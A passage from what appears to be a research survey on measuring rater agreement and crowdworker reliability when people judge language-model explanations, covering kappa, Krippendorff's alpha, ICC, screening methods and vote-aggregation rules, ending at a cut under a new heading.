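κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own mix of answers but gave them without looking at the explanations. If one rater accepts a fraction a of the explanations and the other accepts a fraction b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

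Cohen's kappa is for two raters and ignores the order of grades. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

In this formula, o_ij is the share of explanations that one rater graded i and the other graded j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and the penalty w_ij grows with the distance between the grades.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Crowdsourced studies seldom have the same two people rate everything. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and with different people for different explanations. It is

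α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same explanation, and D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the study. The researcher chooses the distance to suit the answers. For two different answers c and k, with c below k where they have an order, the squared distance is:

| Type of answer | Squared distance between c and k |
|---|---|
| Nominal (unordered labels, yes/no) | 1 |
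| Ordinal (ordered grades) | (n_c/2 + n_{c+1} + … + n_{k−1} + n_k/2)² |
| Interval (grades with equal steps) | (c − k)² |

In the ordinal formula, n_c is the number of times raters used grade c in the whole study. The distance between two grades therefore depends on how many ratings lie between them. Suppose 100 ratings consist of 5 ones, 5 twos, 10 threes, 40 fours and 40 fives. The squared distance from 1 to 2 is 5² = 25, and from 4 to 5 it is 40² = 1,600. With the interval distance, both would be 1. A paper that reports alpha for grades should therefore name the distance it uses, although the choice makes no difference for yes/no answers.

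For example, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected three yes-or-no judgements of acceptability for each of 1,250 CommonsenseQA explanations. Of these, 298 got no yes votes, 227 got one, 328 got two and 397 got three. Pairs of ratings for the same explanation agreed 70.4% of the time, so D_o is 0.296. Raters answered yes 55.3% of the time, so D_e, the probability that two ratings picked at random differ, is 2 × 0.553 × 0.447 = 0.494. Alpha is then 1 − 0.296/0.494 = 0.40, the value in the paper.

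### The intraclass correlation

Researchers who treat grades as ordinary numbers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between explanations. Its simplest form is

ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) MS_W),

where k is the number of ratings per explanation, MS_B is k times the variance of the explanations' average grades, and MS_W is the average variance of the grades within an explanation. This one-way version suits studies in which different people rate different explanations. When the same people rate everything, a two-way version lets the researcher decide whether a rater who always gives one point less than the others counts as disagreeing.

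The ratio γ that Chaganty and colleagues report in the study of news summaries can be converted to the ICC for a single rating, which is 1/(1 + γ). Their γ of 1.00 for overall quality corresponds to an ICC of 0.50.

The choice of statistic depends mainly on the answer format and on who rated what:

| Answers | The same two raters throughout | More raters, or different raters for different explanations |
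|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered labels | Cohen's kappa | alpha, nominal distance |
| Ordered grades | weighted kappa | alpha, ordinal distance |
| Grades treated as numbers with equal steps | ICC | ICC, or alpha with interval distance |

### When almost every explanation passes

Chance-corrected statistics behave strangely when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose raters A and B judge 100 explanations:

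| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 90 | 5 |
| A rejects | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90%. But each accepts 95 explanations, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

If the raters had both accepted 45 explanations, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other ten, with each accepting five of them, they would also have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, which researchers call the prevalence problem.

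Kappa is rightly low here, because A and B never rejected the same explanation, so their answers give no evidence that they can recognise a bad one. But with so few rejections, the data also give little evidence that they can't. If both had rejected five of the ten disputed explanations, and one rater had rejected three of the other five and the other rater the remaining two, kappa would have been 0.64.

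A paper should therefore print the table of counts beside kappa, or at least the percentage agreement and the share of each answer. Researchers can also calculate agreement separately for each answer. For acceptance it is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10) = 0.95, and for rejection it is 0 / (0 + 10) = 0, because the raters never both rejected the same explanation. Some researchers report 2p_o − 1 instead, which is 0.80 here, but this only restates the 90% on another scale. If the study needs raters who can spot bad explanations, the researcher has to include more bad explanations.

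In the GPT-3 study, for example, alpha was −0.01 for ratings of how grammatical GPT-3's explanations of CommonsenseQA answers were. The average rating was 1.0 after rounding, on a scale from −1 to 1, so raters called almost every explanation grammatical and had little to disagree about. Alpha for new information was nearly as low, at 0.09, but the average rating was 0.1, close to an even split. The explanations' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6, close to the 0.58 expected if three raters chose at random between −1 and 1, so these raters did disagree.

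A lopsided distribution of ratings doesn't always lead to a low alpha. In ACORN, the majority of raters judged 93% of explanations relevant but only 72% well written, yet Brassard and colleagues report an alpha of 0.66 for relevance and 0.37 for whether an explanation was well written. Perhaps the few irrelevant explanations were obvious to everyone, while raters had different standards for good writing.

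### Published values for explanation ratings

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rate systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select sentences as their explanation. The table compares the crowdworkers' agreement with that in other studies of explanations.

| Study | Question and answers | Raters per explanation | Selection or training | Agreement |
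|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | acceptable? (yes, no) | 3 crowdworkers | paid exam | α = 0.40 (CommonsenseQA), 0.50 (SNLI) |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | which of two is better? (ties allowed) | 3 crowdworkers | paid exam | α = 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Brassard and colleagues | how good overall? (1 to 5 stars) | 5 crowdworkers | exam, trial rounds, selection by hand | α = 0.61 |
| Schuff and colleagues | does it help me decide if the answer is correct? (1 to 7) | up to 5 crowdworkers | good record on the platform | weighted κ = 0.30 |
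| Shen and colleagues | faithful? (yes, no, uncertain) | 2 experts | written guidelines | κ = 0.81 to 0.97, **after discussion** |

The last column doesn't give a valid ranking of the studies, because their statistics and answer options differ. The mix of explanations can matter even more. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters whether new information in an explanation was relevant to justifying the answer. Alpha was 0.68 for CoS-E explanations but 0.03 for ECQA explanations, although the question and the entry requirements for raters were the same. CoS-E contains both fragments and usable explanations, which are easy to tell apart, whereas most ECQA explanations support the answer. Adding some very poor explanations can therefore raise alpha even if the raters are no more reliable.

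Papers also differ in which ratings they combine when calculating agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues report a pooled alpha that treats each quality of each explanation as a separate item. For GPT-3's explanations of CommonsenseQA answers, the pooled alpha is 0.38, while the alphas for the seven individual questions average 0.24. Raters almost always said yes to the question about grammar, but said yes to the one about new information only about half the time. Pooling counts this difference between questions as agreement about the explanations. They also replaced raters whose removal clearly raised alpha, so their figures are probably higher than an unselected group would have produced.

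Agreement measured after raters discuss their labels is the most likely to mislead, because it doesn't show how often they would agree working alone. Suppose two experts label 100 chains of thought, each calls half of them faithful, and they disagree on 20. Kappa is 0.60. If they then settle 15 of the disagreements through discussion and discard the other five chains, kappa for the remaining 95 is 1. But two new experts working alone would probably still disagree on about a fifth of such chains. The values from Shen and colleagues come from a procedure of this kind. Their experts were supposed to reach consensus or discard the case, so it's not clear why the values are below 1.

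*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting systems that retrieve documents for language models, shows a better way to report this. Two trained annotators coded each paper separately, and a third person settled disagreements. The survey reports the annotators' agreement before that step, 89.8% with a kappa of 0.87 for its main category. It also states that a kappa of 1.00 on 15 free-text fields is not evidence of independent reliability, because the text was entered by consensus.

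### Is low agreement a sign of bad data?

People usually take agreement between raters as a sign that their judgements are reliable. If two people can't agree on whether an explanation is acceptable, neither judgement seems a safe basis for training a filter or deciding what to publish.

Schuff and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.42 for whether the answer was correct, 0.30 for whether the explanation helped people decide this, and 0.33 for whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accept that researchers commonly read such values as a sign of poor annotations. But they say they wanted to find out how automatic scores relate to people's subjective ratings, which vary, rather than to collect clean labels for individual explanations. They also argue that noisy responses need not prevent a comparison of whole systems if the statistical analysis is suitable.

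The average ratings support the raters' reliability when the differences between systems are large. The researchers tested ten real systems and five artificial ones, including one that always gave the correct answer but explained it with random sentences. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, raters gave that system an average of 2.4, compared with 6.2 for correct answers with the right sentences. Another artificial system gave random answers with the right sentences. Its explanations scored 5.4 on the same question, but only 2.1 for helping people understand how the model got its answer. This difference makes sense because good evidence can expose a wrong answer without explaining where it came from, and careless raters would be unlikely to produce it.

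The reply is less convincing for the real systems. Nine of the ten averaged between 5.6 and 6.3 on the first question, and only five people rated each system. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88. In the worst case, where all of that variation came from differences between raters, each system's average would have a standard error of about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.7-point range across those nine systems.

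Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this more directly in their GPT-3 study. They had a second group, none of whom had worked on their earlier tasks, judge the acceptability of the same 1,250 explanations for SNLI. Agreement within each group was modest, with an alpha of 0.50 in the first and 0.47 in the second. But the vote counts show that the groups answered yes at nearly the same rate, 29.3% and 29.5%. Either group could therefore be used to estimate how often people accept GPT-3's explanations, but the disagreements matter much more when deciding whether to publish a particular explanation.

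### Carelessness, vague wording and real differences of opinion

Brassard and colleagues also argue that disagreement can reflect differences in opinion rather than noise. But a low kappa isn't evidence of such differences, since people who don't read the explanations will also disagree. Researchers need more than one round of answers to find out why raters disagree.

The most useful extra evidence comes from having the same raters judge some instances again, once they have forgotten their first answers. Suppose two people agree on 70% of explanations. If each also repeats only 70% of their own earlier answers, inconsistency could account for all the disagreement. If each repeats 95%, they have stable standards that differ. A person can also be consistently careless, for example by always answering yes, so researchers should also check working times and the answers to a few obvious instances.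 Carelessness usually comes from a few raters and affects easy cases as well as hard ones.

Vague wording can also produce stable disagreement, because each rater may stick to a different reading of the question. Comments can help reveal this, as when one of Schuff and colleagues' participants wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Another could just as reasonably have assumed that the answer was correct until something contradicted it. The two would give different ratings without disagreeing about the explanation, and Schuff and colleagues concluded that the question might need rewording.

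A researcher can test this by randomly assigning raters to the old question or to a clearer one. If raters agree more on the clearer question, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement. However, an added instruction can hide a real difference of opinion by telling raters which side to take. The instruction to ignore small differences in timing in the cooking pair is an example. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the disputed point matters to the study.

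Wiegreffe and colleagues deliberately let raters decide what counted as "relevant" to justifying an answer, because they see people's satisfaction as part of what makes an explanation good. Alpha on this question was 0.04 for GPT-3's explanations of SNLI answers and −0.12 for those from e-SNLI. The open wording can't be the only cause of the low agreement, since the same question gave 0.45 for GPT-3's explanations of CommonsenseQA answers. But the SNLI figures alone don't show whether raters had different opinions about relevance or different ideas of what the word meant.

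Disagreement between raters is the best evidence of a real difference of opinion when the question is clear, the raters give the same answers if asked again, and they can explain the pattern in their answers. For example, one rater might reject every explanation that relies on a fact from outside the sentence pair, while another accepts such facts if they are true. Both would reject a false explanation, and each could predict the other's answers. Averaging their ratings would hide that these two kinds of reader want different explanations.

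### The reliability of one rating and of an average

Alpha, kappa and the ICC as given above describe a single rating, but most studies use the average of several. An average is more reliable, because the raters' errors partly cancel out. If V is the variance between explanations and E is the error variance of one rating, the reliability of one rating is r = V/(V + E). Averaging k ratings reduces the error variance to E/k, so the reliability becomes

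r_k = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Wiegreffe and colleagues' pooled alpha for SNLI, 0.31, can serve as an example, although it combines several questions and isn't strictly the reliability of any of them:

| Ratings averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 |

The formula assumes that the ratings all measure the same quality equally well and that the raters' errors are independent. Additional raters must be as careful as the first and understand the question the same way. If all of them overrate fluent explanations, those errors don't cancel out, and averaging more ratings gives a more reliable measure of fluency as well as of quality. The formula also applies only to averages, so if an explanation counts as acceptable only when all three raters accept it, the reliability of that verdict must be calculated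 separately.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that studies which use average ratings but report only the agreement between individual raters understate the reliability of their data. They recommend also reporting the reliability of the aggregate, which they call k-rater reliability. They twice repeated the collection of ratings for WordSim-353, a set of word pairs rated for similarity, and estimated k-rater reliability empirically, analytically and by resampling the ratings. The three estimates were very similar. Explanations are much harder to judge than word pairs, and raters are more likely to share misunderstandings about them, so this check would be worth repeating on explanation ratings.

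A paper may report the reliability of a single rating or of an average of several ratings, which is usually higher. *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion* (2022), a study of how well groups hold together, reports ICCs between 0.94 and 0.98 for the average of its raters. That is the right figure for the study because its later analysis uses those averages. But an average of ten ratings reaches 0.94 even if a single rating has a reliability of only 0.61, so these values are not comparable with a single-rating alpha of 0.50.

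Comparing a small group of raters with a larger one can also overstate agreement. In ACORN, the majority verdict of three raters had a correlation of 0.89 with the majority verdict of all five. But the five included those three, so the three were partly being compared with themselves. Three raters would probably match five new people less closely.

### Agreement on the wrong quality

When Brassard and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen human rater with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, average alpha across their eight questions rose from 0.570 to 0.587. However, the model's answers had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the human majority, and 0.46 on whether an explanation contained unnecessary information. Brassard and colleagues point out that a rater who leans towards the majority view raises agreement. Such a rater would therefore raise alpha more than a person who notices a fault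 the others missed.

High agreement among people can be just as misleading. Suppose a researcher collects 100 chains of thought. In 50 of them, a planted hint changed the model's answer but the chain doesn't mention it. The other 50 had no hint. Two raters who know nothing about the hints judge whether each chain shows how the model reached its answer, and each says yes whenever the text looks tidy. Each says yes to 60 chains, and they disagree on four, two each way. Agreement is 96%, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and kappa is 0.92. But if the first rater said yes to 30 of the chains that omit a hint and 30 of the others, that rater's judgements contain no information about whether a chain omits a hint.

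## How reliable are crowdworkers who are not experts?

Two careful raters can agree that a chain of thought looks tidy without learning anything about a hidden hint. Rereading the text wouldn't help them, because they lack information about the model. In other studies, raters have everything they need on the screen but don't read it. These two failures have different causes and remedies, though people often blame both on a lack of expertise.

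### What a rater needs to know

"Expertise" can refer to at least four things:

- Attention means reading the instance and answering the question that the researcher asked.
- Knowledge of the task means knowing how to apply the possible answers, for example that "entailment" requires the premise to make the hypothesis true and not just likely.
- Knowledge of the subject means knowing the facts an explanation relies on, such as how a drug acts.
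- Knowledge of how models work includes knowing that a chain of thought may be a rationalisation, and which experiments could reveal this.

A person can have any of these without the others. A pharmacist who rates explanations while watching television knows the subject but may give useless ratings, and a crowdworker may well know more about cooking than the researcher. Which kind matters depends on what the raters are asked.

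| Rating question | What the rater needs besides attention |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation about oven mitts grammatical? | good English |
| Does it give enough information to justify "entailment"? | the task: what "entailment" means and how much is enough |
| Is it true that alcohol makes this sleeping pill's drowsiness worse? | the subject, or a reliable source to consult |
| Does "words about preparing food" fit these passages? | the task, and the subject if the passages are technical |
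| Does the chain of thought mention the planted hint? | the task: what counts as a mention |
| Did the leaflet's warning lead the model to answer "no"? | experimental evidence about this model |

For the last question, general knowledge of models is no substitute for an experiment.

### Crowdworkers and trained students

Huang and colleagues found that graduate students agreed with each other far more than crowdworkers did when rating the informativeness and clarity of explanations from 1 to 7. They first hired Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States, had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, and were "Masters", a status that Amazon gives to people with a strong record. These workers' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, whose ratings reached 0.721. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average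 rating from about 16 such crowdworkers would be as reliable as one student's rating.

This doesn't show that graduate education made the difference, because the students were also trained and screened. They attended training sessions with examples of low, moderate and high quality from each dataset. They then took a test in which they judged five explanations on both qualities, and had to get nine of the ten answers right. Two of the eight candidates failed at first, and one failed again after more training, which left seven.

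The two groups also had different incentives. Huang and colleagues paid the crowdworkers for each completed instance, which rewards speed, and paid the students $450 for 30 hours of work. The students spent an average of two minutes on each explanation, twice the recommended time.

The crowdworkers' instructions defined both qualities and showed good and bad explanations of hateful tweets, each with scores from three people. One bad explanation was that a tweet about a blueprint for a political revolution implies that white people like blueprints more than others do, and all three people gave it 1 for both qualities. But Huang and colleagues describe no training session or test for the crowdworkers, and don't report how many took part, how many explanations they rated or how long they took.

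The published screenshots of the crowdworkers' task show only hateful tweets. The students also agreed less about tweets (0.676) than about sentence pairs (0.742), so if the crowdworkers rated nothing else, that could explain a little of the gap, but not most of it.

The students' test also suggests that some crowdworkers can do this job, because its correct answers came from ratings by experienced Mechanical Turk workers, which three experts then checked. Brassard and colleagues provide further indirect evidence. Their crowdworkers, who had passed a test and taken part in trial rounds, had an average alpha of 0.57 over the eight questions in ACORN. They rated different explanations, though, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

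To isolate the effect of education, a researcher would need to compare crowdworkers and graduate students, each with and without the training and test. All four groups would rate the same explanations for the same hourly pay. If the trained crowdworkers came close to the trained students, training crowdworkers would be a cheaper way to improve the ratings than hiring graduate students.

### Crowdworkers and experts on the same texts

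Studies of summaries and stories compare crowdworkers with experts in more detail. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) used computer-written summaries that eight experts had graded from 1 to 10 in an official evaluation. Each summary condensed ten news articles into 100 words. Gillick and Liu had two Mechanical Turk workers grade each of the summaries that eight systems had written on 44 topics. The workers read two expert-written summaries instead of the ten articles, and the study cost $55.

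One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Its summaries read well because a journalist wrote them, but they ignored the other nine articles. The experts gave the baseline the highest grade for linguistic quality, 6.70, but ranked it sixth for overall quality, with 3.64. The crowdworkers ranked it first for both. Gillick and Liu conclude that crowdworkers have trouble separating content from readability.

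Gillick and Liu also conclude that crowdworkers can't recover the experts' ranking, but this is mostly because the crowdworkers badly misjudged the baseline, which was easy to read but left out most of the content. Without the baseline, the crowdworkers' average grades put the other seven systems in the same order as the experts' grades, except for two systems that the crowdworkers scored only 0.04 points apart. When Gillick and Liu adjusted for who had graded what, one of those two fell a further place.

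Differences between judges explained 44% of the variance in the crowd's overall grades and 28% in the experts'. The true difference is probably smaller. Each crowdworker graded only about five summaries, so there were well over a hundred crowdworkers. A statistical model that fits a separate average grade for each of them would explain a good part of the variance even if they graded at random.

The experts weren't perfectly consistent either. The official evaluation happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries. The same expert graded both summaries in a pair, but gave them the same overall grade in only 119 cases, and the average difference was 0.54 points. Two crowdworkers who graded the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, but that figure includes disagreement between people, which the experts' figure doesn't.

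In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers rate short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. People wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote the others. The teachers could tell the two apart. When crowdworkers saw only one kind of story per task, they gave both kinds similar average scores, even though the researchers had accepted only workers who had good records and were from English-speaking countries.

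When a task showed both GPT-2's story and the human-written one for the same prompt, the crowdworkers rated the human-written one significantly higher. Apparently they could tell the difference but had needed a comparison to do so. This supports designs such as the one in *e-ViL*, where each rater judges both a model's explanation and a person's. Even the teachers found GPT-2's stories hard to judge, taking longer to rate them and agreeing less than they did about the human-written ones.

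How far these results apply to explanations depends on what raters are asked. An explanation is often a single sentence, so a rater has less to skim than in a 150-word story. But the tendency to reward good writing is a serious problem here, because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites findings that Mechanical Turk workers are more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content. It also cites advice to have experts rate usefulness and lack of redundancy, which crowdworkers find very hard to assess.

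In ACORN, agreement was highest on questions that had a fairly definite answer in the text. Alpha was 0.87 for identifying which answer an explanation justifies and 0.78 for judging whether it shows the difference between the answers. It was only 0.40 for judging whether the stated facts are true, even though the topics were everyday ones. The prevalence problem may account for part of this low value, because most explanations were factually correct. Crowdworkers rating medical or legal explanations would also not know the facts, and they might agree with one another because they share a misconception.

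A researcher can measure this risk by having experts and crowdworkers rate some of the same explanations. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from both groups to re-examine 14 automatic scores for summaries. A similar study of explanations would benefit from including some that are fluent but wrong, because a sample without them could hide the kind of mistake that Gillick and Liu found.

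### When education and AI experience don't help

In the study by Levy and colleagues, 80 raters judged which sentences in a chain of thought affected later ones, and they averaged only 29%. All of them had a university degree and had passed attention checks, which four other people failed. Their scores did not differ significantly by background.

| Background | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 28% |
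| Another academic field | 30% |
| Bachelor's degree | 28% |
| Master's degree | 29% |
| Already familiar with reasoning texts | 29% |
| Not familiar with them | 30% |

People who used AI more often did no better (the rank correlation was −0.05), and neither did those who expected to do well (−0.09).

Some participants were probably a little better than others all the same. If everyone had had the same chance on each question, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of at most

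√(0.29 × 0.71 / 50) ≈ 6.4 percentage points,

but the actual figure was 8.6. Whatever made the difference, the background questions didn't capture it.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the failure isn't due to a lack of specific expertise. Their study can't quite show this, because they didn't ask about the most relevant kind. Someone familiar with reasoning texts may only have read some in a chatbot. A researcher who often deletes sentences from chains of thought and watches what changes might do better. That skill could also be learnable. A researcher could test this by giving one group practice questions about the same model, with the correct answers, so that its members could notice, for example, how often the model repeats itself.

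The study shows that requiring a degree, or hiring people who use AI every day, does not guarantee valid judgements about what a model's text depends on. The ratings Tutek and colleagues collected from students who knew the field were also a poor guide.

### Records, location and tests

Screening usually starts with a worker's approval rate, the share of their past tasks that requesters (the people who pay for the work) accepted. This excludes few workers, because most requesters rarely reject anything. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%. They tried four sets of worker requirements on the human-written stories, with different workers each time, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

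| Requirements | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| approval rate above 90% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| the same, and at least 1,000 approved tasks | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| the same, and located in an English-speaking country | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The approval rate and the number of tasks made little difference. Location seems to have helped, but when the researchers repeated the last version on another day with new workers, alpha was −0.03, −0.03 and 0.02. On a third day, alpha was again close to the first result. The same study can therefore get very different raters on different days, so there is reason for caution about any single comparison, including Huang and colleagues'. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022) also warns that a simple qualification filter isn't enough.

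A requirement of 5,000 approved tasks also excludes all newcomers, even careful ones. A location requirement excludes fluent English speakers who live elsewhere, and some workers evade it by hiding their location. Brassard and colleagues dropped their location requirement because they considered it an unnecessary barrier for skilled workers. If a study needs workers with good English, a short language test measures that more directly than location does.

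A qualification test shows whether people understand the rating question. ACORN had applicants rate six explanations and listed acceptable answers for each instead of a single correct one, because a test can also exclude people with a reasonable minority view. For example, someone might think GPT-3's explanation of the cooking pair is insufficient because the man is only about to cook. That person has understood the question, but a test that accepts only "enough" will reject them along with people who guessed.

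Training rounds let researchers find and correct misunderstandings before the main study. Wadhwa and colleagues invited 20 trusted workers to four qualification rounds, in which the workers judged 15 answers to questions about news articles. The researchers read all the judgements and the workers' written reasons, then chose eight workers. They later released only 20 tasks at a time, every 12 to 24 hours, to keep the workers from getting tired and careless.

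Even after all this, the workers often disagreed. On whether an answer was complete, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.33. An independent expert read 630 of the reasons workers gave for their labels and found 87% of them plausible, with individual workers ranging from 74% to 94%. A plausible reason doesn't prove that a label is right, but careless workers would probably have given far fewer plausible reasons. The workers had apparently read the material but applied different standards. For one system's answers, one worker chose "complete" 69% of the time and another 43%.

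Huang and colleagues required their student raters to match the researchers' ratings before they could start, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues wanted raters who could defend their own ratings. This probably contributed to the difference in agreement. Training raters towards one standard makes sense if the researcher has a clear definition to apply, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of what different readers find convincing.

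### Checks during the study

An attention check is a question with a prescribed answer, such as "Choose 4 for this question." It catches people who don't read the instructions, but experienced workers can learn to recognise it and then skim everything else. It may also exclude a careful person who makes one mistake in a long session, so it's fairer to remove people only after several failures.

A hidden question with a known answer is harder to spot because it looks like the others. For the cooking pair, the researcher could show an explanation about cricket and ask whether it justifies "entailment". *COMPASS* (2022) describes a study by Ippolito and colleagues in which one question in 11 was a hidden check like this. The workers did little better than guessing on it, which cast doubt on their answers to the other ten.

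The hidden question has to be easy, because one that reasonable people could disagree about will exclude some of them for their opinions. Comparing raters with one another carries the same risk. Gillick and Liu told their workers that they would reject work that deviated from the average scores, which encourages raters to predict what others will say. A worker who noticed that the baseline covered only one article would have had a reason not to mention it. Gillick and Liu also recommend including texts that experts have already scored. This is better because it shows how a group of raters differs from the experts without rejecting anyone's work.

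Setting a minimum time catches people who can't have read the material. Gillick and Liu rejected work done in under 25 seconds, nearly 30% of the total. Most of it had identical scores, usually all tens. Karpinska and colleagues excluded workers whose median time per story was below 40 seconds, which removed 42% of the ratings on average. On the day with the poorest agreement, excluding these workers raised the average coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter approval requirements hardly reduced the share of hurried work.

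The working times that the platform reports can be badly wrong, because many workers open several tasks at once and finish them one after another. According to Amazon, one worker averaged 360 seconds per story. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between the worker's submissions and got an average of 22 seconds.

A minimum time that suits rating stories may be unfair to people who rate explanations. Raters in the GPT-3 study typically judged five explanations in less than 40 seconds, so a minimum of 40 seconds per explanation would have excluded nearly all of them. Raters also get faster with practice. Researchers can set a better minimum by timing a few people known to read carefully.

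Pay affects how carefully people work and who takes part. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites research that put average earnings on Mechanical Turk at $2 to $5 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At such rates, a worker who reads every explanation twice loses income they may need. Low pay also discourages people with better options, including most of those with specialist knowledge.

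Higher pay doesn't always bring better work. Gillick and Liu had to reject more work when they paid 10 cents per summary than when they paid 7. They suggest that the lower rate attracted people who were less interested in money and took more time. This was one informal comparison in 2010, and both rates were very low. Higher pay may also attract more people who want to finish as many tasks as possible, so it works best with checks. Brassard and colleagues paid about $20 an hour and Wadhwa and colleagues about $15, but both had selected their workers first.

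### What a hand-picked group can represent

About 700 people took ACORN's qualification test. The researchers invited the 201 whose answers matched theirs at least 59% of the time to trial rounds, then picked 28 for the main study, or 4% of the applicants. Each of the 3,500 explanations received five ratings, so each person rated 625 on average. The dataset is consistent, but it depends heavily on the preferences of a few people, who were chosen partly because their judgements matched the researchers' own.

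This can bias the results even if everyone who remains is careful. Suppose a quarter of all attentive readers reject any explanation that doesn't say why the other answers are wrong, and the rest accept 80% of a model's explanations. If none of the model's explanations discuss the other answers, readers as a whole accept

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 0% = 60%.

A test that excludes the stricter readers raises the reported rate to 80%. Hiring more raters through the same test makes this figure look more precise without correcting the error.

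How representative the raters need to be depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A selected group is suitable for checking whether explanations meet a written standard. To estimate how many users would find an explanation convincing, the researcher should exclude only people who fail attention or language checks, and keep those with unusual opinions. A study could also have a trained group give most of the ratings and a broader group rate a small sample, to see how far their acceptance rates differ.

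### Raters who ask a chatbot

Every screening method described so far relies on the person who passed the test also giving the ratings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues which found that Mechanical Turk workers were using ChatGPT for writing tasks, and that the people who paid for the work had trouble detecting it. Chatbot use is even harder to detect in ratings, because a number has no writing style to examine.

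Agreement between raters doesn't reveal whether crowdworkers are passing their tasks to a language model, and may hide it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate their 300 explanations three times in separate sessions. The three sets of ratings agreed at an alpha of 0.743, slightly higher than the students' 0.721, and cost $2 in total. Three crowdworkers who passed every task to GPT-3.5 would have looked like excellent raters, although the researcher would have had three sets of ratings from the same model.

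Most of the usual checks offer little protection against workers who use a chatbot. A capable language model can follow an instruction to choose 4, recognise that an explanation about cricket doesn't fit a sentence pair about cooking, and write a plausible reason for its rating. A worker can get past a minimum time by waiting before submitting. A qualification test might favour people who use a chatbot if the model's answers are closer to the researchers' answers than most applicants' are.

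Researchers can look for raters whose answers almost always match a popular model's, but this may also flag honest raters. GPT-4o's answers in ACORN were often close to the human majority's, so a good rater will often agree with the model. It's more reliable to watch people work, in a laboratory or on a video call, or to hire raters the researchers know, as Huang and colleagues did with their students. Both methods cost more than using an anonymous crowd and limit who can take part.

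When crowdworkers use a chatbot to answer, the harm depends on the question. If they only have to say whether a chain of thought mentions a planted hint, the chatbot may well be right, and the researcher can check a sample by hand. If they are asked whether an explanation is convincing, the chatbot's answer doesn't record a person's judgement, even if it matches what most people would have said.

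## How are several noisy ratings combined into one?

Even careful crowdworkers make mistakes and apply different standards, so most studies collect several ratings of each explanation. The researcher then needs an aggregation rule to combine them into a single value. Papers often describe this rule only briefly, but it can greatly change the reported score.

In the GPT-3 study, for example, the three acceptability votes on each CommonsenseQA explanation give very different scores under four rules.

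| Rule | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Average: share of all votes that are yes | 55.3% |
| Majority: explanations with at least two yes votes | 58.0% |
| Unanimity: explanations with three yes votes | 31.8% |
| Any approval: explanations with at least one yes vote | 76.2% |

A paper could truthfully report that people accepted 58% of the explanations, or 32%.

Averaging the ratings preserves the difference between a narrow verdict and a clear one, and the average is more reliable than a single rating if the raters' errors are independent. A majority vote gives each explanation a single label, which is convenient for training a filter, but it treats a two-to-one vote the same as a three-to-zero vote. Requiring unanimity makes sense when publishing a bad explanation would do real harm, but the test gets stricter with every added rater. If each person independently accepts a good explanation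 90% of the time, three people all accept it 73% of the time and five people only 59%, so unanimity scores from studies with different numbers of raters aren't comparable.

The rule for combining ratings can change which system scores higher. Suppose each of system A's explanations gets two yes votes out of three, while half of system B's get three and the other half get none. A scores higher on the average share of yes votes (67% to 50%) and by majority vote (100% to 50%), but B scores higher if the vote must be unanimous (50% to 0%).

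With more than two possible answers, a vote also needs a rule for ties. In ACORN, Brassard and colleagues settled ties in favour of the better label. An explanation rated 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 stars therefore counts as a 4, although its mean and median are both 3.

### Raters with different error rates

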